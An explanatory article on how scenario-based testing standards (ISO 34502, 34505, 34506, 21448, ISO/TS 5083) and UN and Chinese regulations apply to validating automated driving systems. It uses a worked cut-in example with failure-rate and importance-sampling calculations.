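The 24 traffic scenarios combine three road sectors (main roadway, merge zone and departure zone), two actions of the subject vehicle (keeping or changing lane) and four actions of another vehicle (cutting in, cutting out, accelerating and decelerating). Reimann and colleagues translated all 24 into signal temporal logic, a formal language that describes how measured values change over time, using operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". A computer can then search a driving log for each scenario.

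Every formula has the same structure. The vehicles start at a safe distance, they are in a particular road sector, and a manoeuvre then leads to danger. Danger means that the vehicles are closer than the distance in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a published model of safe driving. For a rear vehicle at speed v_r and a front vehicle at speed v_f, the distance along the road is

d = v_r·ρ + a·ρ²/2 + (v_r + a·ρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B)

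or zero if the result is negative. Here ρ is the reaction time, a the rear vehicle's greatest acceleration during that time, b its braking afterwards and B the hardest braking of the front vehicle. With the team's values of 0.6 s, 5, 6 and 8 m/s², the distance in the 100 and 70 km/h example is about 73 m. The 25 m cut-in is therefore well inside the danger zone. In performance model 1 of the UN regulation, danger begins only when the time to collision falls below 2 s, which in this case means a gap of 16.7 m.

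The team tested seven of the formulas on drone recordings of cars on German motorways. The recordings contained no merge or departure zones, and the software could not handle the scenario with three vehicles. A literal reading of ISO 34502 matched 74.2% of the 32,398 episodes in which danger arose after a safe start.

Two ambiguities explained most of the rest. ISO 34502 describes "acceleration" and "deceleration" as differences in speed relative to the subject vehicle. On that reading, a car ahead that brakes hard from 130 to 115 km/h is not decelerating if the subject vehicle drives at 110 km/h. When the team also accepted actual braking and acceleration, the share rose to 93.5%. The second ambiguity was how to apply position tags such as "in front of subject" to vehicles partly alongside each other. Looser position rules raised the share to 96.1%.

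These percentages are the share of dangerous episodes that received any label, and the recordings had no independent labels to check them against. The scenarios also overlap. A slower car that cuts in can also match "deceleration" if the danger arises just after it enters the lane. Reimann and colleagues conclude that the descriptions are unsuitable for classifying events, though they note that ISO 34502 was designed for broad coverage instead.

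The number of cut-ins depends heavily on the definition. The literal formula gave 4,091 and the looser one 9,364, partly because the looser one included cars entering the lane dangerously from behind. An earlier study of the same recordings found 144 cut-ins with a time to collision under 4 s and 7,219 with less than 2 s between vehicles.

### Ranking scenarios

ISO 34505 takes the scenarios from ISO 34502 and helps engineers decide which to test first. It defines three measures.

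*Exposure* reflects how probable a scenario is. A gap of exactly 25 m has a probability of zero, so engineers have to count a range, such as 20 to 30 m. Exposure estimates also depend on the data source. *Integrated Scenario-based Analysis* (Ali, Sullivan and colleagues, 2024) combined ten years of US crash records with recordings of over 34 million miles of everyday driving. Vehicles turning at intersections made up 13.3% of vehicles in fatal crashes but 27.3% of those in police-reported non-fatal crashes. To measure how often drivers turn at all, the team had to search the continuous recordings and found over 2.1 million turns, or roughly one every 16 miles.

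*Complexity* reflects how many conditions, such as more vehicles, changing weather or roadworks, multiply the possible combinations. ISO notes that it can correlate with the effort of setting up a test.

*Prospective criticality* is estimated before the test and reflects the number and weight of the risk factors. One suggested measure is a weighted sum of the expected time to collision and the relative speed at impact. A developer has to reverse the scale for time, because danger increases with impact speed but decreases with time to collision.

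ISO 34505 has an annex on sorting tests by several criteria, but only its title is public. Here is a simple version of such a sort, with invented scores from 0 to 1.

| Scenario | Exposure | Criticality | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday cut-in: 25 m gap, dry, light traffic | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Close cut-in: 12 m gap, dry, light traffic | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Roadworks cut-in: 20 m gap, rain, dense traffic | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

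The priority is the sum of each score times its weight.

| Weights for exposure, criticality, complexity | Everyday | Close | Roadworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | 0.40 | **0.62** | 0.54 |
| 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | **0.64** | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.34 | **0.70** |

Each scenario ranks first under a different set of weights. Multiplying exposure by criticality gives 0.27, 0.18 and 0.15 and puts the close cut-in second. This product is closer to the usual idea of risk as probability times severity. If the budget covers only part of the list, the weights determine which scenarios go untested, so a developer should set the weights before seeing any results.

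### From a scenario to a test case

For the everyday cut-in, a test case with the contents that ISO 34505 lists could look like this.

| Item | Content |
|---|---|
| Identifier | CUTIN-025-DRY |
| Test objective | Avoid every cut-in crash that the reference driver would avoid |
| Inputs | Subject vehicle 100 km/h; other car 70 km/h; gap 25 m at the lane marking; dry road, daylight |
| Steps | Bring both cars to speed, start the lane change, record until the speeds match |
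| Platform | Simulator, then test track |
| Expected result | No contact, and braking no harder than 4 m/s² |

The braking limit is there because a test that required only "no contact" would pass an ADS that brakes at 8 m/s² when 1.9 m/s² is enough, which endangers the traffic behind.

ISO 34505 requires scenarios that a test team can carry out, written in a format defined well enough for software to check a file for errors. For safety objectives, it also requires developers to use ISO 34502, even for city robotaxis. Developers can depart from this requirement if they justify doing so and show that they still achieve the clause's objective.

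After the run, ISO 34505 calls for five checks. The sample gives their headings and a short overview, so the examples are illustrations.

- **Specified against executed test:** if the other car crosses the marking 2 m too far ahead, the braking needed falls from 1.9 to 1.7 m/s² in the 25 m test, but from 6.0 to 4.5 m/s² in the 12 m test. The same error matters far more in the close cut-in.
- **Validity of the simulation:** a simulated car that brakes harder than its tyres would allow invalidates the pass. This check applies only to virtual tests.
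- **Exposure in reality:** a lane change completed in half a second may be so rare that a failure carries little weight.
- **Traceability:** an engineer should be able to follow a result back to the scenario, the requirement and the software version.
- **Coverage:** the count should include only tests that ran as intended. Judging by its subheadings, this clause contains recommendations where the other four contain requirements.

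### Qualifying the simulator

Checking individual runs is not enough when most of the evidence comes from simulation, because an error in the simulator affects every repetition of a test. Suppose a simulator allows braking of 7.6 m/s² on a wet road where the real limit is 5 m/s². The 12 m cut-in needs 6.0 m/s², so the ADS would pass in the simulator but crash on the road.

In October 2026 ISO published ISO/PAS 34506, a scheme for qualifying virtual test environments that covers open-loop and closed-loop testing. In an open loop, the ADS receives prepared data that its output does not change, which is enough to measure how soon it recognises the other car. In a closed loop, its braking changes the gap, so only closed-loop testing can show whether it avoids the crash.

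Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published* describes three levels of qualification for a simulation environment: its performance, the process of developing it and its use. For the cut-in, a team might compare simulated braking with track measurements, check how the supplier controls software changes, and confirm that nobody uses a simulator qualified for dry roads to test in rain. Close agreement with the track measurements would not justify that use. A manufacturer can use the scheme to support evidence for type approval, but still has to meet the regulation's requirements.

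The scope excludes the validation of individual simulation models, such as sensor or vehicle dynamics models. A developer who wants to test the white van in low sun therefore also needs evidence that the simulated camera overexposes as the real one does. The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association has an annex for this, with separate requirements for radar, lidar and cameras.

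## Using the test results in the safety case of a system that relies on machine learning

A pass in the cut-in test is one piece of evidence, and the developer must work out what many such results mean for the safety of the whole ADS. For this purpose, ISO 21448 divides scenarios into four groups by whether the developer knows of them and whether they are hazardous for the ADS. The examples here are invented.

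| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | A cut-in at 25 m on a dry road, which the ADS has passed | The white van in low sun, which the camera software recognises too late |
| **Unknown** | A car towing a boat cuts in. Nobody has tested this, but the ADS would cope. | A van with a mirror-like rear door cuts in. Nobody has thought of this, and the ADS would mistake the reflection for open road. |

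Developers try to shrink both the known and unknown groups of hazardous scenarios until the remaining risk is acceptable. They can already work on the white van, but they have to discover the mirrored van first. Because no amount of testing can prove that no unknown hazardous scenarios remain, the argument about them has to be partly statistical.

In ISO 34502, ISO explains how the standard's clauses support this work.

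| ISO 34502 | ISO 21448 | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | Clause 7, on functional insufficiencies and the conditions that trigger them | Foreseeable risk factors and a catalogue of critical scenarios |
| 4.5 | Clause 9, on the verification and validation strategy | Concrete scenarios to test and a platform for each |
| 4.3 to 4.8 | Clauses 10 and 11, on evaluating known and unknown scenarios | Variations on known hazardous scenarios, which can reveal unknown ones |

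The contributions given for 4.3 and 4.5 fit the titles of 4.4 and 4.6 better. The numbers may be left over from an earlier draft, so a developer who cites this link in a safety case should rely on the content rather than the numbers.

### Where the results enter ISO/TS 5083

ISO/TS 5083 ties each safety case to one ADS feature in a given environment. Only the headings of the relevant clauses are public, so the right-hand column below is illustrative.

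| Part of ISO/TS 5083 | Subject | Use of the cut-in results |
|---|---|---|
| 6.2 | Risk acceptance criteria | Set the failure rate that the results have to meet |
| 7.3 | Verification of the ADS | Show that the ADS meets its requirements, such as no contact at 25 m |
| 8 | Validation | Combine results from all scenarios into a collision rate |
| 9.2.2 | Field monitoring | Compare the assumed number of cut-ins per hour with data from cars in service |
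| 9.2.4 | Change management | Decide which tests to repeat after an update |
| Annex B | Safety of artificial intelligence | Support the claim that the recognition software is good enough |

Computing collision rates is an "example solution" according to the heading of clause 8.5, so developers can presumably validate an ADS in other ways. Clause 8 is little more than a page long, the informative annex with validation examples is about seven pages, and Annex B, which is also informative, is about 17.

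The engineering company HORIBA MIRA led the British delegation in the working group. Its head of functional safety, Ward, explains in *ISO/TS 5083 Has Landed* that ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 were written with human-driven vehicles in mind and that ISO/TS 5083 builds on both. The company sells training and assessments for ISO/TS 5083, so it has an interest in the document's success. The document's scope exempts any ADS already in operation or under development when ISO published it.

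### From failure-free tests to a failure rate

The failure rate of the ADS per hour of driving is a sum over all scenario categories:

R = Σ λ(c) · p(c)

Here λ(c) is the number of times per hour that category c occurs, and p(c) is the probability that the ADS fails in it. Suppose the car meets two cut-ins an hour and the ADS passes all 30,000 trials. The 95% upper bound on p is then about 3/30,000, or 0.0001 per cut-in, which gives a bound of 0.0002 failures per hour. A fleet of 100,000 cars that each drive for an hour a day could still have 20 failures a day.

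An illustrative target of one failure in 10 million hours requires p to be no more than 0.00000005. The developer would need about 60 million trials without a failure, and more if the target also has to cover other categories. On the road, the car would have to drive for 30 million hours to encounter that many cut-ins. If each trial lasts ten seconds, 1,000 simulators running in real time could finish in about a week, but the result would depend on the simulator's accuracy.

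The calculation assumes that the trials contain the same kinds of cut-ins as real traffic in the ODD, in the same proportions. Tests that engineers chose for their criticality do not meet this condition. The trials also have to be independent. If the software always reacts the same way, 30,000 repetitions of one concrete scenario amount to a single result. The ADS has to stay the same throughout, and the estimate of two cut-ins an hour has to be right. With six an hour, the bound would be three times as high.

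### What importance sampling can and cannot save

Importance sampling reduces the number of trials needed by testing dangerous situations more often than they occur in traffic. To correct for this, engineers multiply each result by P(x)/q(x), where P(x) is the probability of situation x in real traffic and q(x) is its probability in the test.

Suppose one real cut-in in 1,000 has a gap under 12 m, but the developer uses such a gap in half of 10,000 trials. Each of these close trials then has a weight of 0.001/0.5, or 0.002. If the ADS fails in ten close trials and no others, the estimated failure probability is 10 × 0.002/10,000, or 0.000002 per cut-in. With ordinary sampling, only about ten of the 10,000 trials would have been close, and the developer would probably have seen no failures.

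This works well only if the failures are where the engineers look for them. The other 5,000 trials, all without failure, leave an upper bound of 0.0006 on the failure rate for ordinary cut-ins, twice the 0.0003 that 10,000 ordinary trials would have given. The developer therefore needs a separate reason to believe that ordinary cut-ins are safe. For braking, the reason is that a larger gap requires less deceleration. But recognition software that overlooks a van may do so at any distance. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, cite a study in which over 90% of automated vehicle crashes happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand.

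Importance sampling cannot correct a wrong traffic model either. If close cut-ins are three times as common as the developer thinks, the true failure rate from them is three times the estimate.

### An experiment with scenarios and simulated traffic

In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source Level 4 system, in a simulated town. They first checked 14 driving skills with separate scenarios. For the cut-in, they took the range of gaps and speeds from 11,701 recorded cases and chose 36 test cases, with an emphasis on high-risk ones. They ran every case three times and counted any collision as a failure. The system passed six of the 14 skills, including the cut-in.

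| Skill | Cases | Runs with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Responding to a cut-in | 36 | 0% |
| Responding to a traffic light | 40 | 0% |
| Merging into a roundabout | 40 | 7% |
| Responding to a vehicle that merges into the roundabout | 74 | 46% |
| Responding to an oncoming vehicle in the lane | 51 | 71% |
| Responding to a pedestrian away from a crossing | 33 | 79% |

Because the cases concentrate on higher risks, the percentages are not failure rates for everyday traffic. The system also overreacted to the other car in 81% of the cut-in runs, a weakness that the cut-in result does not show.

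The team then let the system drive about 3,500 laps in simulated traffic, using importance sampling. At each moment the simulator picked the vehicle most likely to cause a crash and made its dangerous manoeuvres more frequent. The estimated rate was 0.00301 crashes per mile, or one every 332 miles, about 1,000 times the rate of human drivers. The simulator chose the dangerous vehicle using a model of a human driver in place of Autoware, so the method does not search specifically for mistakes that only a machine would make.

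It still found some. In one small roundabout, the system planned a new path around an entering car and then got stuck, but only when the two vehicles were in a particular relative position. Engineers would probably not have written that scenario in advance.

The traffic model produced 2.93 crashes per million miles among human drivers, against 3.00 in Michigan's crash records. The team had adjusted the frequency of human errors in the model to match crash data, which makes this agreement weaker evidence that the model is realistic. The team gave Autoware the true positions of all objects instead of sensor data, so the experiment provides no evidence about learned perception.

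### What scenario-based analysis leaves out

ISO 34502 describes two kinds of analysis. Scenario-based analysis starts with the traffic to identify conditions that could endanger any ADS. It considers only general physical limits, such as a sensor's field of view. System-based analysis examines how the parts of one particular ADS could fall short. ISO 34502 places the limits of a machine learning algorithm that classifies objects under system-based analysis, for which it refers developers to ISO 21448 and ISO 26262.

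This division lets manufacturers and regulators use the same scenario catalogue. Low sun belongs in the catalogue because it affects every camera. But one manufacturer's network might also fail to recognise vans with a landscape photograph printed on the rear door, because its training data contained hardly any. A study of motorway traffic would not reveal this, but a study of the training data might. Engineers could then turn the finding into a test scenario, as ISO 34502 allows. A safety case that contains only passes from a general catalogue does not adequately cover the learned components.

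ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, published in December 2024, provides a framework for closing this gap. It covers safety requirements for AI components, the data for training and testing them, their verification and validation, and measures during operation. For the printed van, a developer could specify how reliably the network has to recognise vans, check that the data include enough unusual ones, and explain in the safety case why the remaining errors are tolerable. The developer would still have to test the whole car, since recognising a van late causes harm only if the car then cannot brake in time.

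Liu and colleagues consider ISO/PAS 8800, ISO 21448 and ISO 34502 inadequate for Levels 4 and 5 because these standards focus on the vehicle's functions and on predetermined scenarios. This criticism is too harsh on ISO 34502, which allows maximum failure rates as test objectives and has annexes on behavioural safety assessment and random testing.

### Does covering the scenarios cover the network's failures?

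Coverage scores for parameters can hide missing combinations, just as the tag scores did. In *Safety-Centered Scenario Generation for Autonomous Vehicles*, Chandra Shekar and Arab (2025) generated over 1,000 simulated scenarios from five parameters, such as the speeds of the car and the pedestrian. They divided the parameters into 7, 5, 8, 9 and 6 steps and reported a coverage score of 1.0, because every step occurred at least once. Nine well-chosen tests would have achieved the same score. The steps can be combined in 15,120 ways, and 1,000 tests can cover at most about 7% of them. A second measure, limited to combinations that the team considered critical, gave 87%.

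Passing all 15,120 cases would not show that a neural network is safe, because none of the five parameters describes what the pedestrian looks like. Liu and colleagues assume that a system that passes one test case will very probably pass similar ones, and on this basis they certify the cut-in skill with 95% confidence from 36 cases. The assumption is reasonable when the outcome depends on gap, speed and braking, but it is much weaker for a neural network, which can respond differently to two nearly identical images.

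A defender of scenario testing can reply that no method covers every possible image, and that ISO 34502 leaves such failures to system-based analysis. This holds as long as the developer carries out that analysis and does not present scenario coverage as coverage of the neural network.

### Do the three classes of scenario suit end-to-end models?

The perception, traffic and control classes in ISO 34502 reflect separate stages that an end-to-end model does not have, because it uses a single network to turn sensor data into a planned path or driving commands. The classes are still useful for finding dangers, because low sun, cut-ins and gusts of wind occur whatever software the car runs.

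Testers can also assess a car without access to its software. Liu and colleagues did this on a test track with a Tesla running Full Self-Driving 12.5.5, which still required a supervising driver. The car passed all ten cases, five with a left-turning vehicle and five with a child-sized dummy crossing the road. Ten passes are weak evidence. Even if the cases had been a random sample, the results would be compatible with a failure probability of up to 26%.

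The developer loses the ability to test the stages separately. The earlier objective of less than one wrongly perceived object in 1,000 hours is hard to check if the network never outputs a list of objects. When the car hits the white van, engineers cannot easily tell whether the network failed to detect it or detected it and responded wrongly. Repeating the cut-in without the low sun would show whether the light matters, but not what went wrong inside the network.

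*Safe2Drive* (2026) tests end-to-end models in 100 closed-loop simulated scenarios. Of these, 75 involve roadworks, 10 involve pedestrians who cross unexpectedly and 15 involve hidden pedestrians or other vulnerable road users. The analysis looks for cases in which a model could observe the danger but still acted unsafely. This makes it more useful for diagnosis than a count of collisions, but 100 scenarios are far too few to establish a low failure rate.

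### Do test results survive retraining?

Programmers who change conventional software can often show which functions the change affects, but retraining a network can alter its response to any image. A failure-free record from the old version is therefore not statistical evidence for the new one. Ordinary repairs raise the same problem on a smaller scale. Autoware's developers fixed the roundabout fault after Liu and colleagues reported it, but the published crash rate comes from the tests that revealed the fault, before the repair.

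Under the assumptions above, engineers could repeat the 60 million simulated cut-ins in another week. Track tests take longer to repeat, and the developer has to justify leaving any of them out.

If developers retrain a neural network on the scenarios it failed and then rerun them, a pass may show only that the network has learned those cases. Developers therefore need to keep some scenarios out of training and replace them once their results have influenced the design.

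### What the regulations require

In June 2026 the United Nations forum for vehicle regulations adopted two sets of rules for automated driving. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that approve vehicle types before sale and recognise each other's approvals. It is not yet in force. According to a United Nations (2026) notification dated 30 July, it counts as adopted after six months unless more than one-fifth of the participating countries object. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 also suits countries with other systems, such as the United States, but binds manufacturers only once a country puts it into national law.

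Japan's representative explained, in a session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations*, that the regulations rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. UN Regulation No. 157, by contrast, has a formula for cut-ins that the system must avoid. The general standard in the new regulations is again a competent and careful human driver, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*, so the manufacturer must argue why its own set of cut-in tests is enough.

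The left column below combines the requirements listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) and UN News (2026). The right column is an interpretation, not an official mapping.

| Required by the UN rules | ISO documents that can support it |
|---|---|
| An audited safety management system | ISO 26262, ISO/TS 5083 |
| Virtual, track and road tests | ISO 34502, ISO 34505 |
| Credible test environments, including simulators | ISO/PAS 34506 |
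| A safety case | ISO/TS 5083, ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800 |
| Monitoring and reporting in service | ISO/TS 5083, clause 9 |

These summaries do not list conformity with any ISO standard as a condition of approval. A manufacturer can use other methods, and a manufacturer that follows every document in the table still has to convince the authority.

China gives prescribed tests a larger role. Its mandatory standard GB 44721-2026 takes effect on 1 July 2027 and covers Level 3 and 4 systems in passenger and goods vehicles, except for automatic parking. Xinhua's *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems* (2026) reports that manufacturers have to carry out simulation, field and road tests during development. SESEC, a European standardisation project in China, reports in *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System* that the standard also sets requirements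 for specific scenarios. Compliance involves a review of the company, an audit of its safety file and confirmatory tests by a third party. A manufacturer selling the motorway ADS in both Germany and China could probably reuse much of its safety case, but would also have to pass the Chinese tests.
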